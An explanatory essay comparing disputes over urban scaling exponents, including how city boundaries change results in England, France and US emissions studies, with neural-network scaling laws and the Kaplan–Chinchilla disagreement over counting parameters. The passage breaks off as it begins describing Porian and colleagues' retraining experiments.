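# What disputes over urban scaling exponents teach about extrapolating neural scaling laws

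## What do urban and neural scaling laws claim, and why does the exponent matter?

A scaling law is a fitted rule for how one quantity changes with the size of a system. Urban researchers fit such rules to wages, patents, crimes and road surface, using population as the measure of size. AI researchers fit them to the prediction errors of neural networks, where size can mean the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. In both fields the rule is usually a power law, and people use it to extrapolate beyond their data, such as to a city with twice its current population or a model ten times larger than any in existence.

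Urban researchers have argued since 2007 over whether their exponents are sound enough for that, and have found several ways an exponent can be misleading. Neural scaling research is younger. No published work appears to compare the two debates in full, so the parallels are inferences unless attributed to a named author.

### The power law

A power law has the form

Y = Y0 × N^b

Here Y is the quantity of interest, such as the total wages in a city, and N is the size, in this case population. The power b is the exponent and the constant Y0 is the prefactor. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = log Y0 + b log N, so a power law appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. The line's slope is the exponent, and the prefactor sets its height. Ribeiro and Netto plot the economic output of Brazilian and American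 cities this way in *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024). The lines sit at different heights because the two economies differ, but their slopes are nearly the same.

If the exponent is 1, scaling is linear and Y grows in proportion to N. Larger cities have more Y per person if the exponent is above 1 (superlinear scaling) and less if it is below 1 (sublinear scaling).

*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) gives a formal reason to expect a power law rather than some other curve. Suppose that doubling a city's population multiplies wages by the same factor whether the city starts with 50,000 people or 5 million, and that the same holds for tripling or any other enlargement. In symbols, Y(λN)/Y(N) = f(λ), where Y is wages, N is population, and the factor f depends only on the enlargement λ. Quadrupling is two doublings, so it must multiply wages by the square of the doubling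 factor. The only smooth functions that behave this way for every λ are powers, f(λ) = λ^b. Wages therefore follow a power law if cities have no special size at which they start to work differently. Whether real cities meet this condition has to be tested with data, but city data usually cover only three or four powers of ten in population. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn acknowledge that other curves often fit equally well over that range.

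### The measurements of 2007

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) started the present debate with *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They asked whether a large city is a scaled-up small one, a question they took from biology. An animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its body mass, so in this respect an elephant is a scaled-up mouse.

To find out, they collected figures for whole national systems of cities, mostly in the United States but also some for Germany, the European Union and China. As far as the statistics allowed, they defined a city as a single labour market, made up of an urban core and the surrounding districts from which a substantial share of people commute into it. For each quantity, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared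 vertical distances to the points. The table shows some of their results.

| Quantity | Cities | Exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private research employment | 266, US, 2002 | 1.34 | 1.29 to 1.39 |
| New patents | 331, US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25 to 1.29 |
| Gross domestic product | 196, EU, 1999–2003 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.46 |
| Serious crimes | 287, US, 2003 | 1.16 | 1.11 to 1.18 |
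| Gross domestic product | 295, China, 2002 | 1.15 | 1.06 to 1.23 |
| Total wages | 361, US, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09 to 1.13 |
| Total employment | 331, US, 2001 | 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.02 |
| Total housing | 316, US, 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Length of electrical cables | 380, Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Road surface | 29, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Petrol stations | 318, US, 2001 | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.81 |

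Bettencourt and colleagues sorted these into three groups. Quantities from social life, such as wages, inventions and crime, scale superlinearly, with exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. Individual needs such as housing and jobs scale linearly. Infrastructure scales sublinearly, at about 0.8. The grouping has lasted. When Ribeiro and Netto plotted more than 550 exponents from 70 papers, the three kinds of quantity clustered around 1.15, 1 and 0.85, with considerable spread.

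The individual estimates vary more in reliability than the grouping suggests. The figure for German roads is based on 29 cities. The interval for European output is so wide that a doubling of population could mean anywhere from 6% to 38% more output per person.

Which side of 1 an exponent falls on has larger consequences than a percentage, at least in the authors' own argument. They imagined a city that spends part of its resources on maintaining its residents, at a cost R for each, and the rest on adding new ones, at a cost E for each. If the resources follow the power law, population grows as

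dN/dt = (Y0/E) × N^b − (R/E) × N

With b below 1, the first term eventually falls behind the second, and the population levels off at a fixed limit. With b equal to 1, the population grows exponentially. With b above 1, the surplus per resident rises as the city grows, and once the first term exceeds the second, the population in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. No city can do that, so Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that resources must run short and that only major innovations, at ever shorter intervals, can postpone a collapse. They estimated the interval at a few decades for a large city.

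That is a lot to infer from a slope of 1.12. The inference holds only if the true exponent is above 1 and if a number obtained by comparing several hundred cities at about the same date also describes how one city changes over many decades.

### Eleven per cent, not fifteen

Output per person is Y/N = Y0 × N^(b−1), so it changes by a factor of 2^(b−1) when population doubles. For an exponent of 1.15, that factor is 2^0.15, or about 1.11, so each doubling of population goes with about 11% more output per person. Popular accounts of urban scaling usually express the exponent as a percentage, and that percentage is usually slightly off.

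The commonly quoted figure is that a city twice the size has 15% higher wages and 15% more patents per head. Bettencourt and West gave it in Scientific American's *Bigger Cities Do More with Less* (2011). A page of the Marron Institute, an urban research institute at New York University, repeats the figure but omits the words "per person". Taken literally, this means a city twice the size produces only 15% more wealth in total.

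The slip probably comes from reading the 0.15 in the exponent as a 15% gain per person with each doubling of population. As Ribeiro and Netto point out, the exponent can be read as a percentage only for small changes, where 1% more people go with about 1.15% more output. A doubling amounts to about 70 successive steps of 1%, each adding about 0.15% per person, and together they compound to 11%. A 15% gain per doubling requires an exponent of 1.20, which is also the rounded value in the abstract of the 2007 paper. The single figure also leaves out large differences between quantities. The measured exponents imply gains per doubling of 9% for American wages and 21% for patents.

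When population doubles, output per person rises about four percentage points more with an exponent of 1.20 than with 1.15. This difference matters little for two cities of similar size, but it grows with the ratio of their populations. A city a hundred times larger than another has twice the output per person if the exponent is 1.15, and two and a half times if it is 1.20.

### Neural scaling laws from the beginning

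A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these parameters so that the network's outputs on a set of examples get closer to the correct ones. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

The size of such a model can mean the number of parameters, N (which stood for population in the urban law), the number of training tokens, D, or compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the network and about four more to work out the adjustments, so C is roughly 6 × N × D.

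The other axis shows the prediction loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Lower is better, so these lines slope downwards, and the exponents measure how fast the loss falls.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the power-law form for language models. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When nothing else limited the model, the loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, tokens to the power −0.095, or compute to the power −0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by 5%. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in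 their formulas depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. The constants are somewhat like the urban prefactor, which differs between Brazil and the United States even though the exponent is nearly the same.

Their formulas have no floor. A large enough model would, on paper, reach a loss of zero, and the authors noted that the trend must flatten before then. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the formula:

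L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

They fitted it to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The first term, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters, data or compute can remove. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 (this b is unrelated to the urban b).

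Two models that took about the same compute to train illustrate the formula. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their analysis, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. By the formula, Gopher's developers could have reached a lower loss with the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and data to minimize the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed sharply with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide it.

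The formula is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it with the rule of thumb people draw from the same work, about 20 training tokens per parameter. It warns that the rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputes the confidence intervals around the constants.

### A million times the compute, or a hundred thousand

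The urban example went from size to output, but AI forecasts often work in the other direction, estimating how much compute a given improvement requires. If reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, halving it requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If the exponent is 0.06 instead, halving it requires 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much. A difference of 0.01 in the exponent, small enough to disappear in rounding, therefore changes the required compute by a factor of about ten.

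The same error of 0.01 in an urban exponent would change the expected output of a city a hundred times larger by less than 5%. Neural extrapolations are more sensitive because solving for size puts the exponent in the denominator, and neural exponents for compute are so close to zero. An uncertainty that an urban economist could ignore can therefore determine whether a training run is affordable.

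An exponent is nearly useless for forecasting without its formula, because formulas differ in how much of the loss they treat as reducible. If developers always split compute in the best way, the two reducible terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula both fall as C raised to −ab/(a+b), which is about −0.15 with their values. Halving the reducible loss then takes only about 90 times the compute, far less than a millionfold. But at Chinchilla's size the reducible part is only 0.25 out of 1.94, so halving it lowers the total loss by about 6%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which treats the whole loss as reducible, the same 90-fold increase lowers the total by 20%.

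### Summary, prediction, mechanism

People ask three different things of an exponent, and the demands rise steeply from one to the next.

A modest use of a scaling law is to summarise data. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) object to ranking cities by per-person figures, because these mix the general effect of size with local factors. They compare each city with the fitted line instead. Bettencourt and West reported that, by this measure, San Francisco and Boston have for decades been richer than their size would suggest, and Phoenix somewhat poorer. The comparison only needs a line that runs through the middle of the points. If a different definition of a city gives a different line, the ranking changes, but no forecast is proved wrong because the line wasn't used to make one.

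To predict beyond the data, the slope has to hold for sizes or dates outside the sample, and a relation found by comparing cities has to hold for a single city as its population changes. The 2007 paper states that scaling relations predict what a city will be like, on average, "as it gains or loses population". In Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There*, Bettencourt said the laws suggest how "your city will behave as it grows". Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) argue in *On the Meaning of Urban Scaling* that, in general, relations found by comparing cities do not hold for a single city.

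Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated to a larger size and tested the prediction. One of their methods used training runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations to estimate the best model for Gopher's compute budget, which was nearly 200 times as large. They then trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This is good evidence that their predicted split of compute between model size and training text was the best one, or at least much closer to it than Gopher's. It is weaker evidence for the exact exponents, since a fairly wide range of exponents would also have favoured a smaller model trained on more text.

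The most ambitious use of an exponent is as evidence of a mechanism. Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, derived exponents from assumptions about how residents meet and how infrastructure networks grow. The derivation gives 5/6 (0.833) for the road network and 7/6 (1.167) for economic output. For American metropolitan areas in 2006, the measured exponents, with 95% intervals, were 0.849 ± 0.038 for roads and 1.126 ± 0.023 for output. The road prediction lies inside its interval, and the output prediction lies outside by about 0.02. Whether the output result is a near miss for the theory or a refutation depends on whether the choices behind the measurement could have moved it by 0.02, a shift that would hardly matter for a ranking of cities.

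In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) say the leading hypothesis is that neural scaling exponents reflect statistical structure in the training data. They caution that the exponents can change with how a network learns or how its data are processed, and that even the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

### Three choices behind every exponent

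Measuring a scaling exponent requires first deciding what to count. For cities, this means drawing boundaries. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn analysed the least-squares slope algebraically and found that merging separate cities pulls the exponent towards 1, and that splitting a city into parts can also hide the advantages of size. For neural networks, it means deciding which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn input tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

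The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods on largely the same training runs to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. The fitted loss formula gave 40 billion parameters, and the other two methods gave roughly 60 to 70 billion.

The easiest choice to overlook is which data to compare. A cross-sectional exponent is fitted across different cities at one date, while a longitudinal exponent is fitted along the history of a single city, and the two can disagree even when both fits are good. Marquis and Barthelemy give the example of built-up area, which often grows more slowly than population across cities but grows in proportion to population in the individual histories they describe, sometimes with a change in density along the way. By inference from the urban case, the corresponding distinction for AI is between comparing different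 models and following one line of models as its developers scale it up. This matters for forecasts because a developer who asks how much ten times more compute will improve its models is asking about a single line of models.

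## How much do urban exponents change when the city boundary moves?

Every population and wage total in a scaling plot depends on where the researcher draws the city's boundary. Next City's *Large Cities Are Less Green* (2014), a news article on this problem, uses New York as its example. New York can mean the five boroughs under one mayor, those boroughs plus Jersey City and New Rochelle, or a still larger area that includes commuters living in Connecticut.

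Researchers mostly use three kinds of boundary. An administrative boundary is the legal limit of a municipality or county. Governments publish statistics for it, but it may cut through a housing estate or include miles of farmland. A built-up boundary follows buildings or population density. France's statistical office joins municipalities into one "urban unit" if the gaps between their buildings are under 200 metres. A commuting zone, also called a functional city, includes a centre and the places that send commuters to it. The 2007 study used this kind of boundary where possible. American metropolitan areas are commuting zones, and *Urban Scaling in Europe* (2015) describes them as a core with a city of at least 50,000 people, plus adjacent counties with strong commuting ties to it.

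Moving a boundary outward usually adds residents in a different proportion from jobs, roads or emissions. A ring of suburbs, for example, adds many residents but few offices. The exponent changes when small cities shift differently from large ones on the logarithmic plot. If every city gained 50% in population and 20% in jobs, all the points would shift by the same amount, and only the prefactor would change.

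Suppose a city of 100,000 people emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a city of a million emits a million tonnes, so that the exponent is 1. Now suppose we redraw both boundaries along county lines. The small city's county is mostly countryside, with a motorway and a power station, so the city's population rises by 50% and its emissions double. The large city already fills most of its county, so its population and emissions each rise by 10%. The exponent falls to 0.86, although nobody has moved and total emissions have not changed.

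### England and Wales, cut up thousands of ways

In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tried a range of city boundaries rather than one. They built these from the 8,850 wards of England and Wales, small electoral districts for which the 2001 census has data.

They first set a minimum density, from 1 to 40 residents per hectare, and joined all adjacent wards that reached it. At 40 only the cores of cities remain, while at very low densities separate cities merge. They then added each ward to the city that received the largest share of its commuters, if that share exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. At 0 a single commuter is enough, and almost the whole country belongs to some city. Finally, they varied the minimum population a cluster needed to count as a city, from none to 150,000. The combinations gave thousands of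 maps of the country's cities.

For their main results, they used a minimum density of 14 residents per hectare, which reproduces the built-up areas visible in satellite images and just keeps Liverpool and Manchester separate. They fitted exponents to these cities, then fitted them again after adding wards that sent at least 30% of their commuters to one of the cities.

| Quantity | Built-up cities (95% interval) | With commuting wards (95% interval) |
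|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |
| Patents, cities above 50,000 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.13) | 0.99 (0.86 to 1.12) |
| Jobs in finance | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |
| Homes | 0.99 (0.98 to 0.99) | 0.99 (0.98 to 0.99) |
| Road area | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 1.04 (1.03 to 1.06) |
| Distance travelled to work | 0.78 (0.76 to 0.81) | 0.82 (0.80 to 0.85) |
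| Green space | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.99) | 1.23 (1.19 to 1.28) |

Under the 2007 grouping, income and patents should have exponents of about 1.15 and roads about 0.85, but none of them does here. Income is the most awkward case for the theory. Its exponent stayed near 1 over the whole range of densities and commuting thresholds, so the expected advantage of large cities never appeared. Michael Batty, a co-author, told Next City that Greater Manchester, with over 2.5 million people, is no richer than a city of 50,000 or 100,000.

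The exponent for green space did change, from slightly sublinear to clearly superlinear, presumably because the added wards are largely countryside. The exponent for patents was superlinear when the minimum city population was 10,000, but indistinguishable from 1 when it was 50,000. Patents are a poor measure for this purpose anyway, because some English and Welsh cities of more than 180,000 people recorded none in a decade, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

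The income result has two weaknesses. Statisticians modelled the ward incomes from a household survey, which could smooth away real differences between places. London is also far richer than its size predicts. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that a world city in a fairly small country may distort the whole system around it, and that it might be better to compare London with other global hubs.

### Opposite answers from two official maps of France

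Moving the city boundary mostly did not produce the expected effect in England and Wales, but it reversed the effect in France. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (Cottineau, Hatna and colleagues, 2015) compared the two definitions of a city that the French statistical office publishes. One is the built-up urban unit, and the other adds every municipality that sends more than 40% of its working residents to the centre.

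Manufacturing jobs scaled with an exponent of 1.175 across 2,226 urban units, but 0.849 across 771 commuting areas in the same country and census. A doubling of population therefore goes with 13% more manufacturing jobs per resident under one set of official boundaries and 10% fewer under the other. The confidence intervals are far apart. The exponents for three other attributes also dropped, from between 1.05 and 1.22 to between 0.90 and 0.98. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) treats such reversals as a serious problem because whether an exponent is above or below 1 matters more than its exact value.

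To find out where the reversals come from, Cottineau and colleagues repeated the English analysis on about 36,000 French municipalities, combining 39 densities, 21 commuting thresholds and 6 minimum populations into 4,914 city definitions. Only the number of dwellings stayed linear under every definition, with exponents from 0.95 to 1.03. Exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.20 for road length, from 0.95 to 1.50 for research jobs, and from 0.33 to 1.29 for the land area of cities.

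Those ranges exaggerate the problem somewhat, since they include definitions nobody would choose. The 0.33 comes from counting only very dense centres, without suburbs. The two official definitions give similar exponents for road length, 0.90 and 0.89. Many attributes also had exponents on the expected side of 1 under most definitions, including jobs in research, finance and management (above 1) and hospitals (below 1).

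For most attributes, the minimum population mattered more than the position of the boundary. Manufacturing jobs scale superlinearly when the smallest towns count as cities, and linearly or sublinearly when they don't. Nearly every small French town has one railway station, for example, so a plot of stations that includes small towns is almost flat at its lower end and the exponent is very low. Among towns above 20,000 people, the number of stations is much closer to proportional to population. Above 50,000 residents, the two official maps also begin to give similar exponents for jobs and other socio-economic attributes, so most of the paradox comes from small places.

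Even the smaller shifts are large enough to matter for some uses, such as testing a theory. Setting a minimum population lowers the exponents for finance and management jobs from around 1.2 to around 1.1. That change of about 0.1 is much larger than the 0.02 by which Bettencourt's theoretical prediction for American output fell outside the confidence interval.

### Are large cities greener?

Whether carbon dioxide emissions scale sublinearly or superlinearly with city population matters for policy, because sublinear scaling would be a reason to steer growth towards the largest cities and superlinear scaling would be a reason not to. Three teams examined this question using the same American data from the Vulcan Project, which maps fossil fuel emissions in fine detail.

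Fragkias, Lobo and colleagues (*Does Size Matter?*, 2013) added up the carbon dioxide emissions of 942 commuting-based areas from 1999 to 2008. The exponent was 0.93 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.95), which corresponds to about 5% less carbon dioxide per person with each doubling of population. After they controlled for density and income, the exponent was indistinguishable from 1. They concluded that city size offers no significant savings and is a doubtful tool for climate policy.

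Commuting areas consist of whole counties, and Oliveira, Andrade and Makse (2014), in *Large cities are less green*, objected to the empty land inside them. They built cities from a grid of squares slightly under a kilometre wide, counted a square as populated if it had more than 1,000 residents, and joined populated squares that lay within 5 kilometres of each other. The resulting 2,281 clusters gave an exponent of 1.38. With longer joining distances it settled at 1.46, or 38% more carbon dioxide per person with each doubling. (Their own figure, a 146% rise in total emissions, repeats the common slip of reading the exponent as a percentage. An exponent of 1.46 implies 175%.)

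When they ran the same emissions data through 274 official metropolitan areas, the exponent fell to 0.92, in line with the earlier study. They attribute this to the use of county boundaries, which makes emissions in large cities look low compared with those in small ones. The land inside a metropolitan area grows only as the 0.51 power of its population, so the smaller areas contain a great deal of uninhabited land, especially around places like Las Vegas and Flagstaff. Emissions from that land are added to the small city's total, which raises the left end of the line and flattens it, as in the two-city example above.

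Oliveira and colleagues therefore regard the clusters as the better measure, but there are two reasons to doubt that. First, the clusters include towns far smaller than any metropolitan area, so the comparison changes the range of city sizes as well as the boundary, and in France the range of sizes mattered most. Second, the emissions map was coarser than the population map. Its squares were 10 kilometres wide, and each town received a share of its square's emissions in proportion to its land area. A town that covers a twentieth of a square gets a twentieth of the emissions, even if it produced most of them. This presumably understates the emissions of small towns and makes the line too steep.

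Louf and Barthelemy (2014), in *Scaling*, looked at transport emissions only and got the same contradiction from two sets of boundaries that both come from the Census Bureau. (Their text calls the larger units metropolitan areas and the caption of their chart calls them combined statistical areas, which are a different thing. Even a paper on this subject can lose track of its boundaries.)

| Study | City boundary | Emissions | Exponent |
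|---|---|---|---|
| Fragkias and colleagues | 942 commuting-based areas | All fossil fuels | 0.93 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 274 metropolitan areas | All fossil fuels | 0.92 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 2,281 populated clusters | All fossil fuels | 1.38 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Clusters with longer joining distances | All fossil fuels | 1.46 |
| Louf and Barthelemy | Metropolitan areas | Transport | Slightly below 1 |
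| Louf and Barthelemy | Urban areas | Transport | Well above 1 |

Louf and Barthelemy say we can conclude "nothing" from the opposite results, at least until someone has a convincing model of why they differ. They call policy based on either result "at best, a shot in the dark". They did have a model for one of the results. In *How congestion shapes cities* (2014), they attribute higher transport emissions per person in large cities to congestion, because a car burns more fuel on the same journey in heavy traffic. But that does not explain why the wider boundary reverses the trend.

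Agreeing on clusters would not have ended the dispute. Ribeiro, Rybski and Kropp (2019), in *Effects of changing population or density on urban carbon dioxide emissions*, used the same clustering method on 3,285 American urban units and found an exponent of 0.48. (This is a different Ribeiro from the co-author of the review with Netto.) The study counted only emissions from buildings and road traffic, but that can't explain the low exponent, since Oliveira and colleagues had found exponents above 1.4 for homes and for road vehicles separately. The difference more likely comes from how the two teams built their clusters or assigned emissions to them. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves do not trust the 0.48, because the fitted line underestimates emissions in large cities and because population rises with land area, so a fit on population alone mixes the effects of the two.

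### The functional-city reply

Defenders of urban scaling agree that the boundary matters, and they see this as a reason to use the right one. In *Urban scaling theory*, Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025) attribute some of the recurring questions about their work to misunderstandings of its nature and purpose. Bettencourt and colleagues argue the case about boundaries in detail in the 2013 paper on the scaling hypothesis, where they define a city as a social network of people who share a place and interact strongly. They write that many official units are at some level "not cities at all".

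This follows from the theory, which derives its exponents from how often residents can meet. A boundary that separates people who work together leaves out some of the contacts that make a large city productive, and one that joins two distant towns groups residents who never meet. Exponents for such units may be accurate, but they measure something the theory does not describe. American statisticians have drawn metropolitan areas since the 1950s, so nobody invented the functional city to save the exponents. On the podcast Mindscape in 2026, Bettencourt compared a city to a bound state in physics, a set of particles that hold together because they interact, and said that researchers can trace it through commuting flows and mobile phones.

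The reply also predicts how a wrong boundary changes the exponent. If output scales with an exponent of 1.15, a real city of two million people produces 2^1.15, or 2.22, times as much as a city of one million. Two separate cities of a million each produce only twice as much as one of them. Treated as one city, the pair falls 10% below the line, and because it is at the large end of the plot, it lowers the fitted slope towards 1. For infrastructure with an exponent of 0.85, the pair has 11% more than a real city of its size, which raises the slope towards 1.

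Bettencourt and colleagues show algebraically that splitting a city can raise or lower the exponent, depending on how its parts differ. For example, if the statistics record income at the workplace, a business district has high income and few residents, while the suburbs have little income and many residents. Splits like this tend to hide the benefits of city size.

### Does the reply save the law?

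Restricting the scaling law to commuting zones would account for some of the evidence against it, because exponents measured for built-up clusters or municipalities would then not be counterexamples.

The results for England and Wales are harder to attribute to the choice of boundary. In *Urban Scaling Reconsidered*, a 2026 literature review, Goff describes the English boundaries as making no explicit reference to commuting, which would put them outside the theory. But Arcaute and colleagues used commuting in the second step of their procedure, and income still had an exponent of 1.01. A defender of the theory could fairly object that the main results cover 535 cities both with and without the commuting wards, so dense commuter towns around London apparently stayed separate, although the functional definition makes them part of London. However, Arcaute and colleagues also tested the official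 European functional zones, the kind of unit that the 2013 paper recommends, and did not find the expected pattern there either. Only 21 of these zones lie in England and Wales, so this result is more a failure to confirm the law than a refutation of it.

The French figures also fit the reply badly. If wrong boundaries usually weaken the effects of size, exponents should be further from 1 in commuting areas than in built-up units, but in the official comparison the exponents for three of the four attributes are closer to 1. Excluding small towns would remove much of the conflict, though the strongest form of the hypothesis sets no minimum city size.

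The reply is less conclusive for carbon dioxide than it seems. A commuting zone contains the people who meet each other, but their electricity may come from a power station outside it, or a station inside it may supply people elsewhere. A boundary that works for explaining wages may therefore be wrong for assigning emissions.

Functional cities can also be drawn in more than one way. Bettencourt told Next City that the ideal is to count everyone who interacts strongly, but that "there's no sharp threshold" for this. The French office sets a commuting threshold of 40% and the English study used 30%, while *Dissecting the Spatial Structure of Cities from Human Mobility Patterns* (2017) proposes boundaries based on people's recorded movements, without requiring density or continuous building. The choice can matter a great deal. For French road length and land area, the scaling regime changes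 under some definitions at a commuting threshold of around 40%, which is also the official threshold.

This freedom can make the law hard to refute. If a wrong boundary usually weakens the effects of size, defenders can blame any exponent close to 1 on the boundary, so critics can never show that the effect is absent. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the boundary rule from data on movement before looking at wages or roads, applying it unchanged in every country, and reporting the exponent for all reasonable thresholds. French jobs for managers and professionals would pass this test, since their exponent stayed between 1.02 and 1.27 under all 4,914 definitions. Road length scales sublinearly on both official maps but superlinearly when cities are defined as dense centres with wide commuting belts, so the result depends on whether that definition is reasonable.

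## Do neural exponents change with what is counted as size and compute?

AI researchers have had their own boundary dispute, over which parameters to count in a model's size. It grew out of the practical question of how to divide a larger compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) gave very different advice. Both groups described the best number of parameters as a power of compute, but Kaplan's group estimated the exponent at 0.73, while the three methods used by Hoffmann's group gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

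Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the exponents for parameters and tokens add up to 1. The token exponent is therefore 0.27 under the first rule and about 0.5 under the second. With 1,000 times the compute, the first rule gives 1,000^0.73 = 155 times the parameters and only 6.5 times the text, while the second gives about 32 times as much of each.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the first rule influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on about half a token per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

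In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took the 2022 law as true, which makes the 2020 exponent wrong, and estimated how much extra compute a developer would need after splitting the budget by the 2020 rule. The extra compute is small within the range that the 2020 experiments covered and grows beyond it. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the increase reaches a factor of 3.7, and it stays below 10 across much of the range of modern training runs. The estimate doesn't show how much compute was actually wasted, because nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule.

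### How leaving out the embeddings bends the line

The embedding parameters form a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their count because, with them included, models with different numbers of layers fell on different lines when loss was plotted against parameter count. Without them, nearly all the models fell on one line.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed with algebra how this choice could produce the larger exponent. Their argument starts from the shape of a model. The length of a row in the embedding table is the model's width. The other parameters number about 12 × layers × width². If designers add layers in proportion to width, the other parameters grow as the cube of the width, so the table grows as their cube root. Writing N for all parameters and M for those outside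 the table,

N = M + w × M^(1/3)

The constant w is about 47,500 for the models in the 2022 paper. When Pearce and Song fitted the power as a free parameter, they got 0.34, close to a third.

Next they used the loss formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. Replacing the tokens D with C/(6N) gives the loss for a fixed compute budget:

L = E + A × N^(−a) + B × (6N/C)^b

At the best N, a slightly larger model would gain as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from training on less text. Setting the derivative to zero gives a × A × N^(−a) = b × B × (6N/C)^b, so N^(a+b) is proportional to C^b and the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)). A later replication proposed a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which give an exponent of 0.51.

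A researcher who counts only M also underestimates compute, as 6 × M × D. The formula in these units is

L = E + A/(M + w × M^(1/3))^a + B × (6M/C)^b

where C is now the underestimated compute. In a very large model the table is negligible and the exponent is still 0.51. In a very small one the table is nearly everything, so the parameter term falls as M^(−a/3) instead of M^(−a). The exponent becomes b/(a/3 + b), or 0.76. Between the two ends the slope rises higher still, because each extra parameter outside the table adds proportionally more and more to the true total. No single power law describes the whole curve. Their formula for the slope at each size gives these values:

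| Parameters outside the table | Table's share of all parameters | Slope at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

The models in the 2020 study ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so most of the range lay on the steep part of the curve. Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to simulate 20 models over that range, then fitted a straight line as if they had counted only M. The slope was 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. A law with a true exponent of about 0.5 can therefore appear to have one of about 0.75. The 2020 slope described small models reasonably well, but extending it to large ones was a mistake.

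They also trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when the embedding table was excluded.

The same adjustment mostly reconciles the two papers on how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.057 at a fixed batch size, while the 2022 formula implies −0.155 to −0.178 for the reducible loss. Pearce and Song got −0.066 to −0.069 when they simulated the 2022 law with small models, leaving out embeddings and the term for irreducible loss. Part of the gap between the two papers comes from omitting that term, not from how size and compute are counted.

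### Retraining the small models

Porian and colleagues investigated the question with more than 900 training runs. They trained 16 models, with 5 million to 900 million parameters, on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They started with roughly the 2020 training setup, then corrected one thing at a time.

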